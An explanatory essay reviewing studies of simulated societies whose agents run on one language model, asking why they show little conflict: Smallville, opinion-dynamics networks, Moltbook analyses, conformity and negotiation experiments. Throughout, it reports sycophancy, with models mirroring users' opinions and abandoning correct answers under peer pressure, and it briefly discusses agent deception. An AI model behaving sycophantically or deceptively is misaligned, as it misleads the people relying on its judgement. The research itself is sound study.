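# Why simulated societies built on one language model show so little conflict

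## What counts as genuine conflict between agents that run on one model?

A simulated society is a software world whose inhabitants move around, talk to one another and keep a record of what has happened to them. Game developers have long built such worlds with hand-written rules, but in newer ones a large language model (the sort of system behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and writes what comes next) generates the inhabitants' behaviour. Each inhabitant is an agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop with a role description, a memory and a set of possible actions. A society is single-model if all its agents run on the same model and mixed-model if they run on models from different developers.

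Agents in single-model societies have a reputation for being polite, agreeing quickly and seldom working against each other. Designers who want drama often have to script it. Yet some such simulations end in an exhausted fishery, violence or fraud. Whether these results contradict each other depends on what each researcher meant by conflict and on what an agent consists of.

### One model, many characters

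In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) set out the design that much later work has adopted. They populated Smallville, a small game town, with 25 agents, all run on one version of ChatGPT. Each time the simulation program calls the model, it sends text about one character to the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. The weights keep nothing from one call to the next, so whatever makes the pharmacist John Lin different from his son Eddy has to be in the text.

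That text starts with a persona, the written character, job and goals of the agent. John's runs to one paragraph: he loves to help people, he lives with his wife and son, he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program cuts the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories. From then on a loop takes over:

- **Observing.** At each tick of the game clock the program hands the agent whatever lies within its visual range and adds it to the agent's own memory list.
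- **Recalling.** The program scores every memory for recency (a value that decays by a factor of 0.995 per game hour since the memory last came up), importance (the model's own rating from 1 to 10) and relevance to the present situation. It scales the three to the same range, adds them with equal weight and puts the top scorers into the prompt. Two or three times a day the model also draws general conclusions from recent memories and stores those.
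- **Planning.** The model drafts the day in five to eight chunks, then breaks these down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.
- **Acting.** When something new turns up, the program asks the model whether the character should react or carry on.

To write John's line in a conversation with Eddy, the model receives John's description and his memories of Eddy. To write Eddy's answer, the same model receives Eddy's description, his memories of John and the line John just spoke. Each agent also has its own partial map of the town, which goes out of date when the agent leaves an area. Two characters run by the same model can therefore have different knowledge and different false beliefs, which leaves room for secrets and misunderstandings.

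The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single word in a personality description can change how an agent acts and plans. Wu, Peng and colleagues, however, argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026) that assigning diverse personas does not guarantee diverse behaviour, because models drift towards an "average persona" that gives typical answers and suppresses the variation found among people. Both can be true. One word may change one agent a good deal while the whole town still varies less than 25 people would, and a character described as quarrelsome may never quarrel.

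### Instruction tuning and sycophancy

Developers first pre-train a chatbot to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Instruction tuning then trains it on selected pairs of requests and good responses, so that it does what people ask. Many developers add preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that human raters like better. This process tends to make the model polite. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning had made their simulated townspeople stiff in speech and too cooperative, but they ran only one model, so they had no untuned town for comparison.

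Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with whoever it is talking to. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, include flattery and echoing a user's beliefs, while Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, focus on agreement with false beliefs. They also emphasize different stages of training. Shapira and colleagues prove that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are over-represented among those scored highest by the reward learned from raters. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage and found that, by the end of instruction tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training.

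In those measurements, instruction tuning raised the rate at which the models mirrored a user's opinions from about 72% to between 80% and 92%, but made them less likely to abandon a correct answer under pushback. The mirroring matters more for simulated towns, where characters mostly talk about parties, candidates and plans, and there is no correct answer to defend. However, both groups studied models responding to a user, while in a town another character's words take the place of the user's. The habit plausibly carries over, but that needs its own evidence.

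### Four things that go by the name of conflict

Agents have a conflict of interest when one can meet its goal only at another's expense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places situations on a scale from pure common interest, where whatever helps one agent helps all, through mixed motives, to pure conflicting interest. Most situations involve mixed motives. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a player who wants the team to win but also wants to score the goals personally.

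*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome among agents with mixed motives that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone. By that definition, a drained fishery is a conflict even if the agents never argued. The paper distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together. Agents whose interests clash can also settle the matter by striking a bargain, so neither a calm conversation nor a bad result is enough to establish whether interests clashed.

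Another kind of conflict is conflict of opinion, which is lasting disagreement about what is true or what should be done. Smallville has a possible example. When asked about the mayoral candidate Sam Moore, the shop worker Tom says he dislikes Sam and finds him out of touch. But in another exchange that Park and colleagues print, Tom welcomes Sam's candidacy as great news, and in a third, John reports that he, Tom and a neighbour have all agreed to vote for Sam. If these exchanges come from one run, Tom's objection did not last beyond the conversation in which he raised it.

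A simulation's log most easily records harmful acts such as theft, violence and sabotage, but an act that looks harmful in the log may not involve any conflict. Some Smallville agents walked into shops after closing time and into a one-person bathroom that was occupied. A program that counted offences might record these as trespassing, though no agent wanted anything at another's expense. Park and colleagues blamed the descriptions of the places. A "dorm bathroom" usually has room for several people, and they expected that renaming it a "one-person bathroom" would help.

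Deception raises a problem of definition. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents torn between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, uses a behavioural definition, which goes by what the agent does, and declines one that requires an intent to deceive. For characters with patchy memories the choice has consequences. Isabella, who runs the Smallville café, told an interviewer that Sam would make an announcement the next day, although the two had never discussed one. A behavioural count needs some rule for keeping out such inventions. An intent-based count needs evidence of what the agent was after, and *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) shows one way to look for it: each agent has a public voice, a private monologue and a channel for whispers, and the researcher compares them. (The monologue is generated text too, so a gap between the channels is a clue and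 no more.)

### Who wrote the quarrel?

Scripted conflict is conflict that the designer wrote into the roles, rules or events. In Smallville, a user speaking as John's "inner voice" told him to run against Sam, and he did. Two candidates for one office have a real conflict of interest, but this one came entirely from the user. Personas make it harder to judge whether a conflict is scripted. John's persona includes a favourable opinion of Sam, but a designer could just as easily have written in a dislike. A reader who sees one character complain about another therefore has to check the persona before calling the complaint unscripted.

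Some experiments script only part of the conflict. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, ten agents interact over 16 turns while a facilitator's script raises the social pressure but leaves open whether they comply, resist or withdraw. *Trilemma* goes further by instructing its agents to cooperate, even though they act for users whose goals conflict. If one agent then deceives another, the designers created the conflicting goals, but the deception went against their instructions.

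Conflict between agents on one model is genuine when something is at stake, the agents hold to their positions after meeting an objection, and no prompt, role or rule told them to quarrel. "Genuine" implies nothing about feelings. Conflict can still be genuine when the rules create scarcity. *The Energy Society* (2026), for example, puts its agents under survival pressure but leaves open how they respond. Personas are harder to classify, because a goal such as earning a living gives an agent an interest, while an instruction to be ruthless comes close to telling it to fight.

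### Two copies of one model at the same lake

Game theory precisely defines one situation where something is at stake, the social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* names the four payoffs: T (temptation) goes to a player who defects alone, S (the sucker's payoff) to a player who cooperates alone, R (reward) to each player if both cooperate, and P (punishment) to each if both defect. The dilemma exists when T > R > P > S.

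Put two copies of one model at a lake, each able to fish lightly (cooperate) or heavily (defect), with invented numbers that satisfy the ordering:

| Catch of copy A | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A fishes lightly** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **A fishes heavily** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, are each told to maximise their own catch. If B fishes lightly, A gets 5 by fishing heavily and 3 by fishing lightly. If B fishes heavily, A gets 1 by fishing heavily and 0 by fishing lightly. Heavy fishing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both copies follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by fishing lightly. The two copies compete even though their weights are identical.

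The shared weights shape how each copy reasons, but the prompt can determine whose catch it tries to maximise. If one phrase is changed so that both copies are told to maximise the town's catch, the totals are 6 if both fish lightly, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Light fishing is now better whatever the other copy chooses, and their interests no longer conflict. This holds whenever 2R > T + S > 2P. If T were 7, the town would do best with one heavy and one light fisher, and the copies would have to settle who does which. If both picked the same role, they would fail through miscoordination, not a conflict of interest.

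The first half of this example is open to a serious objection from superrationality, a line of thought that Hammond and colleagues describe. An agent facing a near-copy of itself may conclude that the other will choose as it does. Then either both cooperate or both defect, and since R > P, a selfish agent should cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that information about similarity can lead models to cooperate even when they are instructed to maximise their own points. But the models' written reasoning showed that they understood "similar" in at least three incompatible ways, from a vague likeness in style or values to a correlation between answers.

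Earlier results were also mixed. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. In two-player versions, telling a model that it faced itself changed its contributions in five or six of nine prompt pairings. With four instances of one model, the effect depended on the model and on whether the prompt was "collective", "neutral" or "selfish". GPT-4o showed no significant change, while Qwen3 with the "selfish" prompt gave more in all twenty rounds. So two copies with opposed interests may cooperate if they know they are copies. A character in a town like Smallville usually isn't told this, and John's prompt, for example, describes Eddy as his son.

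### Four explanations of a quiet society

Suppose a simulated town whose agents all run on one model goes a week without a quarrel. The agents may share values, since having the same weights may lead them to agree on what is fair, and they would then hold back even when they could gain by taking more. Or training may have shaped how they talk more than what they choose, in which case they could stay polite while overfishing a shared lake.

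The agents in Smallville may also have had nothing to fight over. Isabella's Valentine's Day party deprived nobody of anything, so the lack of conflict there is little evidence of how the same agents would behave if they had to share a shrinking food supply.

The fourth candidate explanation is that agents are unable to act on their goals. An agent may have a reason to oppose another but lose track of it between conversations. Isabella's invitation reached twelve agents, but seven stayed away, and four of those seven told Park and colleagues that they were interested but had not planned to come. If this is why a simulated town has little conflict, a more capable model could produce more of it even if the agents' values and manners stayed the same.

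## Which simulations found agents too agreeable to quarrel?

The best-known case is Smallville, where 25 agents lived through two game days. While Isabella was preparing her Valentine's Day party, other agents suggested ideas such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Park and colleagues noticed that she rarely said no, even though the ideas had little to do with her interests or character. Over time her interests moved towards those of the agents she talked to. When an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Spouses were just as courteous. Mei often greeted her husband John formally, asked politely about his day and ended by saying it had been good to talk to him, as always.

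Park and colleagues found this by reading what the agents did and sorting the oddities into groups. They didn't count how many suggestions Isabella received or refused, and no human players ran the same town for comparison, so "rarely" is an impression rather than a measured rate. Some agents were less accommodating. Three of the seven invited agents who missed the party said they had other commitments. One of them, the painter Rajiv, was busy with an upcoming show.

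### Ten agents and a climate hoax

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured agreement among ten agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent had a persona with a name, a job, political leanings and an initial belief about some claim. At each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet about the claim, and the other read it and gave its own opinion. A separate language model scored that opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). All 15 topics had a known right answer, and each had a true version (global warming is real) and a false one (global warming is a conspiracy by governments).

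Two agents started at each of the five scores, so the opinions had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.49. The table gives the final values, averaged across topics, for agents that kept every past tweet in memory.

| Confirmation bias in the prompt | False claim: mean | False claim: spread | True claim: mean | True claim: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
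| Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

With no bias in the prompt, the agents rejected false claims and leaned towards accepting true ones, and their opinions lost more than half of their initial spread. The weak-bias prompt made them more inclined to believe information that supported their existing views. The strong-bias prompt told them to believe only supporting information and to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs".

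"Fragmentation", Chuang and colleagues' term for the result of the bias prompts, overstates what happened. With the strong prompt and a true claim, the final spread of 1.52 was practically the same as the starting one. The designers scripted this conflict by making the agents divided at the start and instructing them to ignore the other side, and the agents stayed about as divided as they began.

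The consensus without the bias prompt is also less social than it looks. In a control condition the agents kept their personas but never interacted, and simply gave their opinion ten times. They moved towards the truth as well. In another run all ten agents started out strongly convinced that global warming is a hoax, and their mean still fell from +2 to −1.3. Many standard models of opinion change can't produce that. They make an agent's new opinion a weighted average of existing ones:

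o′ = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₁₀o₁₀, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

Averaging opinions that are all +2 can only give +2, so the pull must have come from outside the group's stated opinions, most likely from what the model learned about the climate in training. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a similar result. Under an averaging rule, opinions should stay within their starting range, but in some model families the support for the correct answer moved outside it. The pull has limits, though. When all ten of Chuang's agents started out strongly denying that warming is real, they moved only from −2 to −1.2.

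So these agents agreed with the model's knowledge more than with one another. The topics made this easy because they had settled answers (one was whether the sky is blue on a sunny day). People tend to quarrel about policies and political leaders, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that questions about these have no such answers.

Agents can also converge for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), agents running on Llama or Mistral models began in two opposed camps but always converged on agreement with the statement under discussion. Mistral agents accepted nearly every argument in favour of the statement, whatever their starting position. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers switched between a positive and a negative form of the statement, so the agents seem to have been inclined to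 agree regardless of what the statement said.

### Opposed agents do disagree, with some oddities

An agent that gives way in conversation may not have had much of a view to begin with. To account for this, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed each agent alone before it talked to anyone. The survey measured the agent's preference on one of nine topics, from taxes to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, on a scale of 1 to 5, and scored its openness to persuasion. They then paired agents to discuss the topic, and another model, Qwen3-32B, rated each conversation from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

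The main result does not fit the idea of agents too agreeable to quarrel. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, agents with the same preference averaged 3.76. Agents at opposite ends of the scale averaged 1.90, which is fairly close to complete disagreement. The closer tests turned up behaviour that the agents' own survey answers would not predict:

- Telling both agents to take a firm stance should push opponents further apart. Instead, it raised agreement between them by 0.20 points.
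- Among pairs with opposite preferences, those least open to persuasion agreed the most.
- Two agents who shared a strong dislike averaged only 2.6, against 4.8 for two who shared a strong liking.
- Even with identical preferences, the topic alone shifted agreement by up to 0.71 points.

Mooney and colleagues conclude that agents drift towards agreement regardless of who they are. The first two results support this, although 0.20 on a five-point scale is a small drift. The third counts against it, since people who dislike the same thing should agree about it. The judge model may partly explain that result, because it could score a conversation full of complaints as disagreement even when both speakers are complaining about the same thing.

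The experiment also has no human comparison group. Its expectations come from psychological theories of persuasion and attitude, and nobody checked whether people in the same set-up would meet them. The models are small too, with between 0.6 and 12 billion weights. Five of the nine tested passed the basic test that agreement should fall as preferences diverge, and the four that failed all had 4 billion weights or fewer. Only one of the nine passed the test that closed-minded opponents should agree least.

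### Games that people had already played

*Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* found that groups of language models playing Dungeons & Dragons were more cohesive and less creative than human groups. In this game, each player speaks for a character in a shared adventure. The researchers first measured creativity and group cohesion in the text of 985 human games. They then had language models play seven games, each with the same characters, opening scenario and turn order as a human game. The seven games had five to seven players and ran for 69 to 502 turns. Simple persona prompts did not eliminate these differences between the model and human groups.

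This is a human baseline, which Smallville lacked, but seven games are few and the researchers call the work preliminary. Cohesion is not the same as the absence of conflict. The characters usually travel as one party and face the same dangers, so they may have little to fight over. A text-based measure of cohesion could also rise simply because players repeat one another's wording.

Agents can be less agreeable when the game itself puts players at odds. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* repeated a large experiment in which people on a network had played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, using nine open models under the same rules and payoffs. With the model the researchers selected, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had in the human group. The match was less consistent below the level of the whole group, but the fall in cooperation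 shows that these agents were not too agreeable to defect.

### Almost nobody argues on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew much attention in early 2026. Its agents run on a mix of models because tens of thousands of people have each connected their own. If agents agree because they run on the same model, Moltbook should have more conflict than a society built on one model.

For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They used a language model trained on human debates to classify how messages related to earlier ones. It labelled 34.18% as support, 1.26% as rephrasing and 0.01% as conflict. Agents also rarely downvoted. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, whereas downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit.

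The remaining 64.55% of relations had no argumentative connection. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment ever received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own thread. Disputes had little chance to develop without these exchanges, so the 0.01% partly reflects a lack of interaction. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of this to how the platform works. Every 30 minutes, an agent's software fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server, and the agent works through it with no memory of earlier sessions. Upvoting was not an explicit step on the checklist, so the lack of votes is weak evidence about approval. The instructions also encourage each agent to "be the friend who shows up", so at least some of the friendliness was scripted.

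Zerhoudi and colleagues took their human figures from earlier studies and did not run their classifier on a human forum. Other researchers made a more direct comparison in *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), matching five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar subjects. On Reddit, 66.3% of comments replied to another comment, compared with 6.4% on Moltbook. The agents seldom took up a challenge, and there were almost no public corrections.

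*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compares threads on Moltbook and the Taiwanese bulletin board PTT in which someone passes judgement on a third party. On Moltbook, once one reply had sided with the original judgement, 83.6% of threads never received a dissenting reply. In one thread, all fourteen turns agreed or elaborated. In a PTT thread about insurance fraud at a group of maternity clinics, the first replies also agreed, but in the fifth turn a user defended the fraudster as a public benefactor, arguing that the country needs more births. Moltbook threads are shorter, which leaves less room for a late objection, but the researchers checked this and ruled it out as the explanation. Neutral additions were equally common on both platforms, at 22%, so the shortage on Moltbook was specific to disagreement. This is better evidence than the 0.01% figure because it comes from threads where agents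 did respond to the point.

*MoltNet* (2026), however, counted only explicit antagonism towards another agent and found about as much of it in Moltbook posts as in Reddit posts. The difference was in the comments, where people were markedly more hostile and agents stayed calm. Later comments on Moltbook were substantially more likely to contain conflict when the post or an early comment did, but quarrels didn't build up in the replies as they do among people.

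*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) roughly compares Moltbook with a single-model simulation in which personas replied to Reddit posts. On a measure where higher scores mean more similar contributions, human Reddit scored 0.225, Moltbook 0.321 and the simulation 0.458. Moltbook was thus closer than the simulation to the human range of subjects. Its tone was no closer, with less toxicity and more positive sentiment than even the simulation. The Moltbook threads did not match the Reddit posts in subject, so the comparison holds only for averages. Still, it does not support the hope that mixing models restores conflict by itself.

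All Moltbook figures are uncertain because nobody can verify that a given post came from an autonomous agent rather than a person or a simple bot, as *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) makes clear. In the platform's first three and a half days, more than a third of messages were exact copies of viral templates.

### Networks that split into camps

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) summarises older mathematical models of opinion, which can end in consensus, clusters or fragmentation, depending on how much disagreement an agent tolerates. Simulations with language models have also produced outcomes other than consensus. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), agents moved to extreme positions when they talked in an echo chamber, a group in which they mostly hear their own view.

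Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) report the largest such split in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*. They ran thousands of agents on ChatGPT and gave each a starting opinion but no biography. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, chose whether to talk to a contact or a stranger, and tried to persuade that agent, which then updated its view. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control. By the end, the rest had divided into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp.

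At first, the left-leaning camp was much larger than the right-leaning one. Some right-leaning agents changed sides after talking to an agent who shared their opinion. Piao and colleagues then prompted the agents to check their messages, reasons and opinions for consistency with their current position, and the camps became balanced. The prompt was partly responsible for this balance, because an agent that keeps checking itself against its current view is harder to persuade. The number of neutral agents had already fallen without the prompt.

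No prompt in the main runs told the agents to favour their own side or avoid the other. They were told to persuade, which makes them more combative than the residents of Smallville, but agents who try to persuade each other can still end up agreeing. It mattered more that they could choose whom they interacted with. When Piao and colleagues replaced the network the agents had built with a fixed or random one, a single camp came to dominate. This partly explains why Piao's agents split while Chuang's reached consensus, because Chuang's program paired agents at random, so they couldn't avoid opponents. The topics also differed, so this can't be the whole explanation. The camps in Piao's simulation survived largely because only 7.4% to 10.2% of interactions were with the opposing side.

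Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave 500 agents on GPT-4o-mini a bare social network where they could post, repost and follow. After 10,000 steps they measured how far agents followed their own party, using the E–I index:

The formula is (E − I) / (E + I), where E is the number of ties to the other group and I is the number of ties within one's own.

The average over five runs was −0.84, which means that about 92% of these ties stayed within a party. Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 produced the same qualitative pattern. The agents' partisanship came from their personas, which the researchers drew from a survey of American voters, but the sorting was unscripted. Hiding users' biographies or showing agents more posts from the other party barely changed the sorting. But Larooij and Törnberg did not measure whether agents' opinions changed, and a network in which everyone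 follows like-minded accounts can be peaceful.

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy analysed a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a live social network with 32,000 agents. They found that similar agents tend to connect there too, much as similar people do.

### What the researchers were measuring

Most of this evidence concerns opinions or tone. The table sorts the main studies by the kind of conflict they measured.

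| Kind of conflict | Studies |
|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* |
| Conflict of opinion | Chuang and colleagues; *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*; Mooney and colleagues; Zerhoudi and colleagues; *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?*; *Do AI Agents Gossip?*; *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*; Piao and colleagues; indirectly, through who follows whom, Larooij and Törnberg |
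| Harmful acts such as theft or violence | None |
| Deception | None |
| Tone, compliance or cohesion, which are none of the four | Park and colleagues; *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups*; *MoltNet*; *AI-human hybrid conversations* |

In the one study of conflicting interests, cooperation fell, which studies of conversation alone could not have shown.

Another limitation is the age of the models. Smallville, Chuang's network and Piao's camps ran mainly on versions of ChatGPT, and Larooij and Törnberg's network ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini. The newest models in these four studies and in Mooney's pairs are DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, all from 2025, so none of the five tested a model that is current in October 2026. The Moltbook data may include models that were current in early 2026, but only 1.5% of agents named their model in their profile, and 89% of those named Claude.

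## Why do agents built on one model agree so readily?

Researchers have proposed at least five causes, and several may operate at once. A conversation with little conflict looks much the same whichever cause produced it, but the effect of changing the model's training, the number of turns, the way the program calls the model, or the wording of the prompt should differ depending on the cause. Some experiments have made such changes.

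### Training that rewards agreement

Preference training can reward agreement because its scores come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will pick. If people tend to pick the answer that agrees with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that preference data favoured agreeable-sounding answers, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). An agent trained this way might concede early in a negotiation, even when conceding is bad for it.

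If tuning is what limits conflict in simulated towns, a town run on a base model, which has only learned to predict the next piece of text, should have more quarrels. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, compared base and tuned models on quiz questions rather than in a simulated town. They kept only questions that the model, when asked alone, answered correctly with a probability above 0.8. Then they asked again, adding texts in which three other models all argued for the same wrong answer. The tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B switched to the wrong answer on 75.75% of 400 questions.

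Base models gave in to pressure at least as often as their tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered four model families and three ways of presenting the pressure. In one comparison, the base version of a Qwen model gave in 92.0% of the time and the tuned version 37.9%.

So training to please can't be the whole explanation for why models give in to their peers. A base model continues text, and after three speakers have answered "A", another "A" is a likely continuation whether or not the model tends to please. Training to please could still matter in a simulated town. The models in the experiment were small, at 7 to 9 billion weights, and they lost nothing by giving up a correct answer about Kant. We can't tell from the experiment whether a base model would defend its share of a food supply.

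### Each reply becomes part of the next prompt

When one agent speaks, the program adds its words to the next agent's prompt. A view in the prompt is more likely to appear in the reply, and if the reply repeats it, the following prompt contains it twice. This loop can occur even when the agents run on different models and the models weren't trained to please. If it causes the agreement, agents should agree more as the turns go by, and less when the program withholds the others' words.

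*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that feedback loops and requests to reconsider made models more sycophantic than they were in a single turn. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of one small model answer hard maths and science questions and then revise their answers twice. In some runs, the copies debated by reading one another's reasoning before revising. In others, each copy saw only its own earlier answer, or read reasoning about unrelated problems. The debating teams were no more accurate than copies that revised alone. In the worst case, agents adopted the most common answer among their peers 85.5% of the time.

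Conformity was already high when agents read only two peers, so if agreement does grow with exposure, much of the growth comes early. Starting with more varied answers did not preserve disagreement. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, the copies' first answers varied more and conformity increased. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because agents that start out further apart have more to conform about.

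Unanimity seems to matter more than the size of the majority. In a version with four other models, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the subject model gave in on fewer than 13% of questions as long as one of the four argued for the right answer. When all four were wrong, the rate jumped to 80.25%. Just adding a closing line that said all the perspectives agreed raised the rate from 35.75% to 81.00%. In a simulated town, one agent that holds to its position might therefore keep a disagreement going.

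These figures come from prompts that presented the other models' words as a user message. When the prompt presented the same words as the model's own earlier output, three wrong responses out of four were enough to change 60.25% of answers. How readily agents agree can therefore depend on where the programmer puts the other characters' lines in the prompt.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, looked at much longer conversations. Three agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic, a goal or roles. To track what they talked about, the researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The usual measure of similarity between two texts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

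cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when the lists point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

The agents kept using new words, but the average distance in meaning (one minus the cosine similarity) between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was only 0.192. Reddit discussions on matching topics covered a wider range of meaning. Kong and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of intervention, including mixing model families, using uncensored variants and steering the models' internal activity away from sycophancy. None reliably widened the range.

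A single model that read only its own output levelled off in a similar way, which suggests that the cause is the feedback loop rather than politeness between agents. But the measure tracks the range of subjects and ideas, not agreement, so two agents who spent 1,000 rounds arguing about one fence would also score low.

### Copies start with the same ideas

Copies of one model have the same weights, so given the same prompt, they have the same odds of producing each possible answer. Personas and memories shift those odds, but if the shift is small, most copies will still produce the same popular answer and have little to argue about. Unlike the feedback loop, this explanation predicts that agents will agree before they read each other's messages. It also predicts that giving them different private information should bring back disagreement.

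*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that models repeat themselves. The researchers gave models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot use and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

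Those similarity scores make the answers seem more repetitive than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to one request share a subject and often a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after allowing for these shared features. Neither team collected answers from people, so it is unclear whether 50 people would have been more original.

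Some of the repetition is visible without embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing only the prompt raised the measured variety.

Shared ideas would explain why Chuang's agents moved towards the truth even when they never interacted. But Mooney's agents with opposed preferences did disagree when they met, so a persona can give copies something to argue about. Shared ideas also don't remove a conflict of interest like the one between the two copies at the lake.

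### One call writes every part

A program can call the model separately for each speaker, or it can have the model write the whole scene in one call that includes everyone's goals. With a single call, neither character has to find out what the other will accept, and the model can steer both towards a settlement. If this is why agents agree, separate calls should bring back conflict even with the same model and personas.

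Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, made that comparison with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. They used 90 scenarios and 40 characters from Sotopia, an existing test environment. In one scenario, a character is selling an antique chair for $100 and the other has the private goal of buying it for $80. Each model ran 450 simulations in each of three modes:

- In Script mode, the model sees everything and writes the entire conversation in one go.
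- In Agents mode, the characters take turns, and the call for each character contains only what that character knows.
- In Mindreaders mode, the characters also take turns, but each can see the other's goals and secrets.

GPT-4 then scored how far the characters had achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. Overall, Script and Mindreaders scored significantly higher than Agents. When two strangers at a party tried to find a mutual friend, Mindreaders did about as well as Script, so the advantage came from access to the other character's information. In Script mode, where the model had already seen both characters' lists of friends, the mutual friend's name came up 13% of the way into the conversation on average, compared with 39% in Agents mode.

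In bargaining scenes, however, Mindreaders scored significantly lower than Script. Knowing the other side's goals was therefore not enough, and writing both parts in one call must have helped too. Script scenes ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with only 30% for Agents scenes, where characters tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

In one printed example, two friends, Naomi and Lena, are on a road trip. Naomi has driven for five hours and wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. In Script mode, Lena notices that Naomi is tired and suggests that they stop somewhere for a while. In the other two modes, Lena expresses sympathy and is as polite as any Smallville resident, but she holds on to her own goal and doesn't offer to drive.

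Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and put it back into Agents mode. Its bargaining scenes now ended in a sale 93% of the time, and its bargaining scores rose considerably. The researchers attributed the higher scores to an overly agreeable style it had learned from the scripts, in which speakers settled without really negotiating. The model hardly improved at finding a mutual friend, because imitating a writer who knows both friend lists doesn't help an agent who knows only one.

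Good negotiators make deals too when there are terms both sides can accept, so a deal doesn't prove agreeableness. The 30% may also partly reflect incompetence. Agents mode produced long-winded, repetitive dialogue, and human raters found the Script scenes more natural. A designer who judges conversations by how natural they sound could therefore choose the mode with less conflict.

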